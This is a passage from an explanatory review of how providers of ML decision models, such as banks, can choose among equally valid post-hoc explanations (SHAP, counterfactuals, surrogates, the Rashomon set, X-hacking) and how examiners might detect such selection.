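Its fidelity is 90%, and by symmetry so is that of "refuse everyone in a listed postcode". The rules "refuse everyone with both flags" and "refuse everyone with either flag" also reach 90%. No rule using only these two flags can do better, so all four are equally good by fidelity, the standard measure of quality.

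The four rules would still leave an examiner with very different impressions. The low-income rule is wrong about ten applicants, and the bank refused five of them although their only flag was the postcode. An examiner looking for discrimination would most want to see those five cases, but they count the same as any other error in the fidelity figure. Researchers have produced surrogates that appear fairer than the models they imitate while keeping high fidelity, according to earlier work that Hinns and colleagues review.

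### Why a provider would use the freedom

Hiding discrimination, often called fairwashing, is the most studied of the motives that Goethals and colleagues list. A provider may also want to escape blame for mistakes. After a crash, the maker of a self-driving car might select an explanation that points to human error and leaves out a design flaw.

Other providers might use explanations to promote their beliefs. An organisation that favours strict immigration rules might have a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate, and publicise only explanations that stress language skills and employment and leave out government support. A provider might also give worse explanations to applicants it wants to discourage. A lender, for example, could tell them that they need a far higher income, while telling favoured applicants that a slightly smaller loan would be approved.

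Explainers can also profit from the explanations they choose. A rejected job applicant might be told that knowing the programming language Python would have secured an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. A healthcare provider might favour explanations that lead to expensive treatments, and an insurer ones that lead to cheap treatments. An online platform might give each user the explanation that fits their opinions, to keep them on the site.

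These are scenarios, not documented cases, so they show what a provider could gain but not how often this happens. The range of possible motives makes it harder for a recipient to correct for selection. Someone who suspects fairwashing can be wary of any explanation that leaves out the sensitive feature. But an explanation chosen to sell a course may have nothing obviously missing, and the recipient may not know which motive to suspect. Not every motive is bad. Goethals and colleagues mention that providers might avoid explanations that reinforce stereotypes, though they doubt that unregulated firms should make that decision.

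### How far sanity checks and defaults narrow the choice

A bank cannot defend every conceivable explanation. Bordt and colleagues agree that sanity checks can rule out some methods, such as those whose results do not depend on the model. They also mention principled ways to choose LIME's bandwidth. But the checks remove only bad methods. Every row of the table above would pass a check for dependence on the model, because each one depends on the weights in the bank's score.

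Good defaults narrow the choice further. If a bank always uses the same version of SHAP and compares applicants with a large, representative set of past cases, small decisions about the data should matter little. *RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing between the training data and the full dataset has a negligible effect as long as the two have similar distributions. Patel's stable rankings also support this. More computing power reduces the randomness, and can remove it when there are few enough features. The disagreement study could calculate exact Shapley values for the criminal defendants because their seven features gave only 128 combinations.

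Common defaults do not achieve all of this. Bordt and colleagues used the settings recommended in each method's documentation where these existed, and the methods still disagreed. The 42.9% figure comes from samples of 100 reference cases, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. Replacing the sample with a small number of averaged cases, another common option, made repeated runs agree much better but changed what SHAP was calculating. In 78 to 90% of comparisons on the same borrowers' data, the top three features then differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than the researchers' benchmark. An explanation can therefore be the same on every run and still depend heavily on a choice the recipient never hears about.

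There is also no obvious default. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight versions of SHAP that differed in how they filled in absent features. Some used zeros or averages, and others used values from real cases, from similar cases or from cases with a particular output. No version scored best on every technical measure, and good technical scores did not correlate with clearer explanations or greater user confidence. The paper recommends versions that draw on real cases, because people found some of these clearer. That would exclude several of the eight but keep both the marginal and the conditional versions, which ranked different features first in the toy example.

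Defaults are therefore most useful for removing noise and odd settings within a single method. They do less to limit the choice of method or comparison group, where results can differ most. For the toy score, a rule requiring marginal SHAP with the last 100 applicants as the comparison group would leave the bank with one answer, 1.6 for income and 1.8 for the postcode. Without such a rule, the bank can use SHAP correctly and report any postcode value in the table, from 0 to 2.25.

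## Choosing among equally accurate models

Under such a rule, the bank would still choose the model. It has to decide what kind of model to use, how to prepare the data and how to set many technical options, and different decisions often produce models that are about equally accurate. If those models have different explanations, the bank can pick one whose explanation it likes and then apply the required method to it correctly.

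### The Rashomon set

Statisticians noticed that many different models can be about equally accurate long before post-hoc explanations became common. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a linear model that uses five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of them usually give an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three imaginary models of this kind that shared few variables, so a reader would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables are important.

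Other kinds of model behaved similarly in Breiman's experiments. Removing a random 2 to 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same accuracy. This is a problem for scientists because, as Rudin notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), they can't tell from the data which model generated them. A provider with something to hide could take advantage of this by choosing whichever of the equally accurate models suits it best.

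Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave a formal definition. Take a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : L(f)\le L(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}$$

where $L(f)$ is the average error of $f$ on new cases. Their reference model is one that the analyst fixes in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses. More often, researchers use the best model they have found. If that model gets 20% of cases wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that gets at most 21% wrong. Nobody can list all of these for a complicated class, so experiments work with whichever good models a search happened to train.

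Fisher and colleagues also measured how much the models in the Rashomon set rely on each feature. They scrambled one feature by giving each person someone else's value, then divided the model's error after scrambling by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the error. The lowest and highest ratios in the set form a range for that feature. If the range for postcodes starts at 1, the bank can find a good model that does not rely on postcodes. If it starts well above 1, every good model relies on them.

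### Two features that always coincide

The simplest case needs only two features. Suppose that in another bank's data, every applicant with a low income lives in a listed postcode, and nobody else does. Of its last 100 applicants, 30 have both flags and 70 have neither. The bank refuses anyone who scores 4 on the formula

score = a × (low-income flag) + (4 − a) × (postcode flag)

An applicant with both flags scores a + (4 − a) = 4, and one with neither scores 0. The bank can set a anywhere from 0 to 4 without changing anyone's score, so every value in that range is equally accurate on these data by any measure.

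The explanation of a refusal does depend on a. Both flags have a mean of 0.3, so marginal SHAP attributes 0.7 × a to a refused applicant's income and 0.7 × (4 − a) to their postcode.

| a | Income, marginal SHAP | Postcode, marginal SHAP | Income, conditional SHAP | Postcode, conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
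| 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Under the marginal version, all the credit can move from one feature to the other, because the method combines the applicant's values with other people's and so runs the model on someone with a low income and an unlisted postcode. No such person appears in the data, and their score depends on a. They would score 4 if a is 4, and 0 if a is 0. LIME's altered copies include the same imaginary people, and its attributions would be a and 4 − a. Counterfactuals also depend on a. Only a higher income would have reversed the refusal if a is 4, and only a different address if a is 0. For any value in between, either change would have been enough.

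Conditional SHAP uses only combinations that occur in the data. Everyone with one flag has the other, so either flag alone raises the average score from 1.2 to 4, and the two features share the 2.8 equally whatever a is. A bank that had to use this version would gain nothing by choosing a. But an applicant could not tell from it whether the formula includes postcodes, since the postcode gets 1.4 even when its weight is zero.

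A bank that sets a to 4 can truthfully say that its formula ignores postcodes, but it still refuses everyone in the listed postcodes. An examiner who compared refusal rates by postcode would find the same pattern for every value of a, but one who read the marginal attributions could conclude that postcodes were the only factor or had no effect, depending on a.

The two flags don't have to match exactly, and real features rarely do. If the flags differ for only 3 applicants in 100, a rule based on income alone and a rule based on postcodes alone disagree about those 3, so their accuracies differ by at most three percentage points. If the bank tolerates a gap that large, it could defend either rule.

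### Different explanations from similar models

Models trained on real data also differ in this way. Bordt and colleagues trained two models to predict how patients' diabetes would progress, using ten features. The linear model was right for 71% of patients in the test set, and the random forest, a large collection of decision trees, was right for 74%. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a patient on whom they agreed.

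Counterfactuals carried over between models no better. On the German loan data, the researchers used a model made of decision trees to generate a varied set of counterfactuals for a typical applicant. Fewer than half of them also worked for a simpler model that had made the same decision and was almost as accurate (74% against 76%). An applicant who follows such advice for a year may therefore find that it no longer helps if the bank has since replaced its model. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none.

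In another comparison, they trained two linear models on the breast cancer data. The one trained on the correct diagnoses was 96% accurate, and the one trained on random diagnoses was 36% accurate. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, probably in part because a patient whose measurements are far from the average will get some large attributions from almost any set of weights. No provider could defend the second model to anyone who checked its accuracy, but a recipient who saw only the explanation might not notice that it had learned nothing.

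These illustrations do not show how often good models have different explanations, but other researchers have studied larger groups of models. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models to predict a car's next action from a description of the traffic around it. The models were all of one kind and differed only through randomness in training. They performed within 2% of each other, yet SHAP ranked the features differently enough for the researchers to report significant disagreement. They also cite an earlier experiment that is closer to the duplicate flags example. Researchers trained models from different starting points to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset, and the explanations still disagreed.

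*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) found that SHAP explanations varied widely among models trained on fewer than 128 cases, and that the explanations of good models mostly converged as the number of cases grew. A large bank should therefore have less choice among explanations than a small one. But more data helps to separate two features only if it includes people who have one without the other.

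### X-hacking

Sharma and colleagues, who introduced the term X-hacking, measured how much choice of explanation an ordinary search for an accurate model provides. They used 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each dataset, they trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline and recorded which feature had the largest SHAP values on average. They then ran an automated machine-learning tool for one hour, which tried many kinds of model and settings and selected only for accuracy. The researchers treated any model more accurate than the baseline as defensible, and counted how many of these did not have the baseline's top feature among their top three.

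In about a third of the datasets, the search found no model that was both more accurate and moved the feature out of the top three. In a similar share, almost every more accurate model moved it out. In the rest, only some did.

The last group gives a provider the most freedom, because it contains better models that demote the feature and better models that don't. Where almost every better model demoted the feature, the baseline's explanation was the unusual one. A provider who wanted to hide the feature would hardly have to select a model there, since an honest search for accuracy would probably hide it too. The test for a defensible model was also lenient. A model had to beat an untuned random forest, but it did not have to come close to the best model found in the hour. A stricter test would have left the provider with fewer models to choose from.

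A feature can keep its importance rank while its apparent effect reverses. In data on heart disease, the importance of the top three features, including the patient's height, barely changed from model to model. Several models that were more accurate than the baseline made greater height appear to lower the risk, while others, including the baseline, made it appear to raise the risk or to have no simple effect. An analyst could publish only a model of the first kind as evidence that tall people have healthier hearts.

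When Sharma and colleagues made the search aim for a particular explanation as well as accuracy, it found a defensible model without the feature in its top three for 15 of the 23 datasets, taking less than six minutes for 14 of them. Every attempt to move some features out of the top three failed. The researchers have no evidence that anyone has done this outside the laboratory, but they show that it no longer takes much time or expertise.

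They attribute the differences between datasets to redundancy, where several features carry the same information. In simulated data, where they knew how the features were related, they could reverse a feature's SHAP values without losing accuracy only when other features contained the same information. A model can drop one of the duplicate flags because it still has the other, but dropping a feature with unique information makes its predictions worse. Credit was also harder to shift between two similar features when the measurements were noisier.

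Sharma and colleagues conclude that if all the features are independent of each other, nobody can manipulate the SHAP values without affecting accuracy. A provider who can accept slightly lower accuracy can still manipulate them slightly. A lender's features are unlikely to be independent, though, because income, occupation, rent and postcode all carry some of the same information. The features an examiner most wants to know about are often redundant. A postcode is suspicious partly because it can stand in for race or wealth, and the same overlap makes it easy to replace with other features.

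### Explanation hackability

A recipient would like to know how much choice the provider had. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, proposed a score for this, which they call explanation hackability. Take all the models in the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}$ and list the $k$ most important features of each. Then find the feature $j$ that appears in the most lists:

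$$\text{XHack}=1-\max_{j}\frac{\text{number of models in } \mathcal{R} \text{ with } j \text{ in their top } k}{\text{number of models in } \mathcal{R}}$$

If every good model has income among its top three features, the score is 0. If the most widely shared feature is in the top three of only 40% of good models, the score is 0.6, and a provider can find good models with very different top-three lists.

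The paper interprets a score of 0 as leaving no room for manipulation, which is too optimistic. Suppose all ten good models have income among their top three features, and five also have the postcode there. The score is 0 because of income, but the bank can still hide the postcode by choosing one of the other five models. The score describes the most stable feature, while a provider usually cares about a particular feature that may be much less stable. The range that Fisher and colleagues defined is more useful here because it is specific to a feature.

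The score also depends on the number of features. Each model's list contains $k$ features, so with $p$ features in total, the most widely shared one must appear in at least $k/p$ of the lists. With $k$ = 3, the highest possible score is 0.4 for a dataset with five features and 0.97 for one with 100. Comparing two tools on the same data is therefore safer than comparing two datasets.

Woźnica and colleagues compared AutoGluon and H2O, two tools that automatically search for accurate models, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The best models ranked cases by risk about equally well, averaging 0.856 for AutoGluon and 0.852 for H2O, where 1 is perfect. The tools differed much more in hackability. When the tolerance was small, AutoGluon's median score was close to 0, so its good models largely shared at least one leading feature. H2O's scores were clearly higher and varied more across datasets.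 Both tools' scores rose as the tolerance grew, but the gap remained.

H2O's good models differed more than AutoGluon's in which features mattered, even though H2O's were mostly of a single type and AutoGluon's were more varied. An examiner therefore can't assume that a provider who considered only one type of model had little choice of explanation.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They limited H2O to 20 models because larger runs exhausted the computer's memory. That probably didn't raise its score, since a small group of models has fewer chances to disagree. But AutoGluon's larger pool contained many models with similar predictions, and near-copies of one model make agreement look more general than it is. The researchers also calculated importance in the same way for all of AutoGluon's models but in different ways for different types of H2O model,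 so H2O's score may include some disagreement between the measures. The study is better evidence that the choice of tool can matter than that H2O is riskier.

An examiner can also use the variety of good models. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, relied on race and sex. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they studied the class of models that predicted its scores fairly accurately and calculated how widely those models' reliance on such features ranged. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This assumes that at least one model in the class relied on these features as much as COMPAS did. If so, COMPAS's actual reliance falls within the range, and the company cannot change that range by choosing what to explain.

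### Choosing a model for its predictions

With the duplicate flags, the bank's choice of *a* changed the explanation but none of the decisions. A provider may also choose a model because of how the model decides a particular case. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of selection on four public datasets. For each dataset, they first took the best of at least 600 candidates as a reference model, as an analyst with no stake in any individual case might. They then trained a pool of more than 2,000 models that differed only in ordinary choices, such as model type, settings and the treatment of missing values.

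A model counted as good if its Brier score was at most 1% worse than the reference model's. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The table gives the share of people in the test data for whom at least one good model reversed the reference model's decision.

| What the model predicts | Brier score only, 1% tolerance | Several metrics, 1% tolerance | Brier score only, 5% tolerance |
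|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Rearrest of defendants | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Income above $50,000 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Credit risk in Germany | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The German dataset has only 1,000 applicants, and 26 good models were enough to reverse almost half of the decisions in its test data. The income dataset has nearly 49,000 people, and 90 good models reversed fewer than 5%. The tolerance matters just as much. Increasing it from 1% to 5% raised the share of decisions reversed for home-equity credit almost fivefold. A provider who can decide what counts as "about as accurate" therefore has a good deal of freedom.

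For the middle column, a model also had to do well on standard measures of how well it ranked people by risk, how closely its predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies, and how evenly it gave favourable decisions to different groups. These extra requirements reduced the share of reversible decisions by about a quarter on three datasets and by two-fifths for the defendants. They helped because a model can match another on one average measure and still do worse on others. Many models still passed every check. Chou and colleagues also found that someone who edits a trained model directly can reverse almost any single decision with hardly any change in measured performance.

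The percentages assume that the provider can use a different model for each person. A bank that applies one model to everybody cannot reverse all these decisions at once, because a model that gives the decision it wants in one case may not do so in the next. The figures are more relevant to disputes, where the provider might defend a decision with a new model instead of the one that made it. Chou and colleagues suggest that firms keep dated versions of their models to prevent this.

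The percentages also don't show how far a provider can change an explanation. For the duplicate flags, the share of reversible decisions would be zero. A bank that wants to defend a refusal needs a model that still refuses the applicant but has a more convenient explanation. The experiments by Bordt, Sharma and their colleagues are better evidence about that.

Chou and colleagues also tested whether an existing method for settling disagreements between models would undo the selection. The method finds groups of cases where two models disagree, compares both with actual outcomes, and corrects the one that is further off. After this correction, both models gave the reversed decision for 31% of the defendants when the researchers had picked the second model to reverse that person's decision, and for 7.5% when they had picked a good model at random. For home-equity credit the figures were 6.5%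 and 1.1%. However, most randomly picked models agreed with the reference model about a given person from the start. The comparison therefore shows that deliberate selection still reverses more decisions than random selection after the correction, but not that the correction itself favours the person who made the selection.

The same freedom extends to estimates that combine many predictions. Chou and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how much climate change has contributed to extreme wildfire growth in California. Their data covered 17,910 fire days from 2003 to 2020, and on 380 of these a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. A model learns from the actual weather how likely such growth is on each day, and then predicts how likely it would have been in a pre-industrial climate. If $\bar{p}_0$ is the observed frequency of extreme growth and $\bar{p}_1$ is the average predicted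 probability without climate change, the share of the risk due to climate change is

$$\text{FAR}=1-\frac{\bar{p}_1}{\bar{p}_0}$$

The reference model gave 0.32, or about 120 of the 380 days. Among good models with a 1% tolerance, the estimate ranged from −0.11 to 0.48, and a negative value would mean that climate change had made extreme growth less likely. Researchers can check a model's accuracy only on weather that occurred, but the estimate also depends on its predictions for weather that nobody observed, and models that agree on all the available data can differ on those predictions. Marginal SHAP has a similar weakness when it runs a model on applicants who do not exist.

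Requiring several metrics narrowed the range of estimates to between 0.01 and 0.32. This removed the estimates below zero, but also all those above the reference model's figure. A company facing a claim for damage from its emissions would want a low estimate, and it could still pick a model that attributed almost nothing to climate change.

Courts usually consider a single event, and the choice of models was wider for single events. On 89% of the 380 extreme days, at least one good model reversed the direction of the estimated effect, and on 72%, at least one that also passed the other metrics did so.

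## Detecting that an explanation was selected

An examiner who suspects that a bank's explanation is false can check it against the model. If the bank says that a higher income would have reversed a refusal, the examiner can run the model with the higher income. A true explanation that the bank selected because it was convenient will pass this test. To detect the selection, the examiner has to find out which other explanations the bank could have given and how it was supposed to choose among them.

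### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations. They start from the explanation specification, the full recipe behind an explanation. It contains the models $\mathcal{F}$ that the provider considers, the methods $\mathcal{A}$ that it uses to search for counterfactuals, and a criterion $u$ that scores the results. For an applicant $x$, the specification allows the explanations

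$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x) : f\in\mathcal{F},\ A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

where $A_f(x)$ is the counterfactual that method $A$ returns for model $f$. The criterion ranks them, and any explanation that does not rank first counts as cherry-picked. So if a bank's criterion is "fewest changes", and it reports a counterfactual with three changes when its own procedure also produced one with two, it has cherry-picked.

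A bank that reports its second-best explanation has cherry-picked, whether it did so because of a software bug or to hide discrimination. The specification also needs a rule for ties, such as reporting whichever explanation the search found first. Each random seed counts as a separate method, so a bank whose specification allows ten seeds must run all ten and report the best result.

Hinns and colleagues assume that the specification is reasonable and that the provider fixed it without regard to the results. An examiner sees only the specification the provider states and cannot observe whether the provider fixed it that way.

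### Naming the criterion afterwards

Their invented loan example shows why this matters. The closest counterfactual in it depends on how distance is measured. The applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract and an income of €25,000, and the model would approve five versions of her application.

| Version | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
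| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

Under "fewest changes", version 1 ranks first, so reporting version 3 would be cherry-picking.

For the scaled distance, the bank rescales income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and the five versions becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A change of gender or contract counts as 1. The straight-line distances for the two leading versions are:

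Version 1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

Version 3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Version 3 now ranks first, and it does not change gender. A bank that sees the table before it names a criterion can name scaled distance, and every figure it gives the examiner will be correct. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the provider omits the criterion it really used from its stated specification. The bank could even defend scaled distance as the better criterion, since three of the versions tie when ranked by number of changes.

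The ranking also depends on the scaling. If the bank scaled income over a range of €20,000 instead of €10,000, version 1 would be closer again, at 1.011 against 1.021. An examiner with only this case cannot tell whether the bank chose its criterion or scaling to get a result that favoured it. They have a better chance with many cases, because a criterion that happens to favour the bank once may not keep doing so.

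### Rerunning the procedure

Hinns and colleagues tried to detect selected explanations using American census data and a model that predicts income. They imagined a provider that secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. The examiner had the model, the code and the random seeds, and could reproduce the ten explanations per person that the provider had chosen from.

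Rerunning the procedure exposed the provider when it claimed to report the closest counterfactual, because its explanations were never closer than the best of the ten and were further away on average. When it claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the first ten cases showed no discrepancy, but in 8 of the first 100 the reported explanation was worse than the best available one.

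The two claims differ because many counterfactuals change the same number of features, while distances are rarely equal. When counterfactuals tie on the number of features changed, the provider could usually avoid the sensitive features and still match the best score. If the selection were detectable in 8 of every 100 cases, an examiner who checked ten at random would miss it 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), while one who checked 100 would almost certainly find it. An applicant who could check only her own explanation would find nothing wrong 92% of the time. A stated rule for breaking ties would help the examiner, because the provider would also have to justify passing over an equally good explanation that the rule put first.

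Without the seeds, the examiner has to rely on statistics, such as whether the provider's explanations change more features than usual. Hinns and colleagues tested this by running the search with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They did each run twice, once allowing all features to change and once holding the sensitive ones fixed, and averaged the number of changes over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one.

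The tool changes one feature at random, then two, and so on, and stops at the first combination that reverses the decision. Restricting the search can improve the result by excluding changes that have no effect, so an unusually high number of changes is weak evidence of selection. When two honest runs are compared, each should come out worse about half the time, so a worse result is only about 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 times as likely if the provider restricted the search. There was similar overlap in distance and in how closely the counterfactuals resembled real people.

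SHAP has the same problem, since its leading features can change from run to run. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, two runs for the same refused applicant gave top-three lists with no feature in common. If a bank reported one list and the examiner's rerun produced the other, the mismatch would not show that the bank had rerun SHAP until it got a list it preferred.

An examiner may learn more from the sizes of the attributions than from their order, because the sizes varied much less between runs. An attribution whose size is far outside the range seen in repeated runs would therefore be more suspicious than a change in the ranking.

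### Which disclosures reveal a selected model

A provider can also select the model, in which case even perfect agreement with the disclosed code proves little. Chou and colleagues describe what an examiner could detect as the available information increases. They distinguish between providers that train many models in the ordinary way and pick a convenient one, and providers that edit a trained model directly. Each row of the table adds to the information in the rows above it.

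| The examiner receives | Directly edited model | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Answers to test queries | Passes | Passes |
| Training data and code | Detected | Passes |
| A plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

Documentation does not reveal whether a model was edited or selected, because a provider can truthfully describe an edit as "post-processing" and a selection as "model search". Queries do not help either, since edited and selected models both answer them consistently. An examiner with the data and code can retrain the model and detect an edit when the result does not match, but a selected model will match because the disclosed code did produce it. The disclosure contains no record of the discarded models.

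The table assumes that providers avoid outright lies because they fear the penalties. It also overstates how much registered plans limit a provider's choices. If the plan is to try several kinds of model and keep a good one, the provider can still choose among the good ones. A provider could also search privately first, then register a plan that leads to the model it liked.

Chou and colleagues then reviewed what 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings, require in ten areas, including credit scoring, hiring, insurance and bail. All ten areas require some documentation. In most, regulators or courts can ask to test the model, and in most they can demand the data or code. None requires a plan registered in advance. If the table is right, a bank that selected its model could therefore satisfy every requirement they found.

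*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that scientists can expose selective reporting without registering their plans in advance. It points out that not all selection is harmful. A woman who reports a positive pregnancy test but not a drug test on the same sample has not made her claim to be pregnant any less reliable. Her claim would be less reliable if she had taken 100 pregnancy tests and reported only the one that was positive. The paper says researchers can reveal harmful selection by declaring that they have disclosed everything relevant, sharing their data and code, and reporting whether their result holds under other reasonable analyses.

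A bank's declaration is reliable only to the extent that the bank fears being caught. But an examiner with the data can do the other analyses without trusting the bank. Sharma and colleagues propose that the examiner run their own automated search for accurate models, plot the SHAP values these models give the feature in question, and see where the bank's reported value falls. A value at the extreme end of the plotted range, or outside it, would be consistent with X-hacking.

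This evidence is stronger when the bank's model is rarer among the good models. Suppose that a bank with something to hide always reports a model that gives the postcode no importance, and that an honest bank picks at random among the good models. If 2% of good models ignore the postcode, the bank with something to hide is 1 / 0.02 = 50 times as likely as the honest bank to report one. If half of them do, it is only twice as likely, so the test is weakest when the bank has the most such models to choose from.

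The examiner also has to decide which models to include. Sharma and colleagues accept that nobody can try every possible model and that the ones tried may not be representative. As a second check, they suggest comparing the steps in the provider's code with the provider's description of them and with normal practice in the field. This could catch an odd choice, but X-hacking combines choices that are each easy to defend.

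### When the examiner has only the explanations

Rejected applicants or journalists might pool the explanations a bank has sent out, without knowing anything about its model or explanation method. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable in this position if the model, method and criterion are unrestricted. If every model and method is possible, any counterfactual could have come from some combination. To show that the bank did not cherry-pick, an examiner would have to rule out a better explanation among all conceivable ones, and no general procedure can do that.

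These assumptions are extreme, and the result depends on the examiner not knowing the criterion. If the examiner knew that the criterion was "fewest changes" and every model were possible, any explanation with two changes would count as cherry-picked, because some possible model would reverse its decision after a single change. The proof is best read as describing a recipient whom the provider has told nothing.

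Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the possible explanations for one person are usually finite, though there may be far too many to check. Proving cherry-picking can be much easier than ruling it out, because a single better explanation is enough to prove it. But that explanation must come from the stated specification, because an examiner who finds it with a more powerful search program has shown only that the bank's method was poor.

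Knowing what kind of model the bank uses rules out some sets of explanations. Suppose it claims to use a linear model of income and gender. It tells one woman that she would have got the loan with an income above €50,000, and one man that he would have got it with an income below €50,000. In a linear model, extra income either always raises the score or always lowers it, so the two explanations cannot both be true of such a model.

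Hinns and colleagues generalise this with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class of models can divide into two groups in every possible way. For linear models with two numerical inputs, it is three. If the bank's explanations imply behaviour too complicated for the class of model it says it uses, its account of its model or method must be wrong. However, a bank that truthfully reported using a linear model, but picked the most convenient of its true counterfactuals, would pass this test.

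The check is also of little use for large neural networks, which can fit very complicated patterns. According to *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023), earlier research on audits found that a provider can always manipulate a sufficiently flexible model without detection, even when the examiner knows the class of model. Retail banks have long used simple linear scorecards, but Hinns and colleagues note that they do so mostly by custom and that the law does not require it.

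### Surrogates that look too fair

An examiner can check more in a surrogate than in a counterfactual, because a surrogate applies to everyone. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for detecting surrogates that a provider has fitted to look fairer than the model they imitate. The examiner needs data on a group of customers, the model's decisions about them, and the ability to run the surrogate on the same customers.

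Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 50 of each looks fair, but it must refuse at least ten men whom the model approved and approve at least ten women whom the model refused. Its fidelity can still be 90%, with errors that go in opposite directions for the two groups.

An honest surrogate with the same fidelity might get 10% of the approvals and 10% of the refusals wrong in both groups. The numbers it approves are:

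Men: 54 + 4 = 58

Women: 36 + 6 = 42

The gap is now 16 points, so even this surrogate makes the bank look fairer than it is. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever an imperfect surrogate has the same error rates in both groups:

gap in the surrogate = gap in the model × (T − F)

Here T is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F is the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves. In the example, 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16. An examiner therefore cannot treat every understated gap as deliberate. The test instead measures how much the surrogate's error rates differ between the groups and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

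On three public datasets, the difference grew as the researchers made surrogates look fairer. In one case, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the difference. They also considered a provider that knew about the test and tried to pass it. For one model of criminal defendants, which had a gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate with no gap could still pass at a lenient threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest-looking surrogate that passed had a gap of 10.7 points. A stricter threshold limits how much a provider can understate the gap but raises the risk of accusing honest providers.

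The test can show that a surrogate is misleading, which matters if the bank relies on the surrogate in a dispute. But an examiner who has the decisions and knows each customer's gender can measure the bank's unequal treatment without a surrogate, by comparing the approval rates of 60% and 40%.

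## How much a correct explanation reveals about the model

Suppose a regulator fixed the model, the explanation method and the settings, and the bank computed each explanation correctly. A recipient could still learn very little about the model, because many different models may have the same explanation for the same applicant. How much an explanation reveals depends on which models it rules out.

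Günther and colleagues made this idea precise and tested the common methods against it. They started from the conjecture that a model with useful explanations for every case must be simple. They first called the paper *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and later renamed it *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* The new title fits better because some of the theorems concern explanations that are informative even about very complicated models.

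### Which models remain possible

Imagine a recipient who knows only that the bank's model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row. When she learns the model's output for a case $x_0$, she can discard every model that would have given a different output. This leaves

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F} : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

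The explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$ then lets her discard every model that would have had a different explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

For counterfactuals, where several can be true at once, the smaller set contains every model for which the reported one is true.

If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. "We refused you because your score was too low" is true but trivial. Any explanation that depends only on the applicant's data, such as one that names whichever of her figures is furthest from the average, is also trivial.

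Ruling out a few models is not enough, however. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero for almost every applicant. Reporting that slope rules out only the trees that happen to jump at exactly this applicant's data. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random labels:

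$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right]$$

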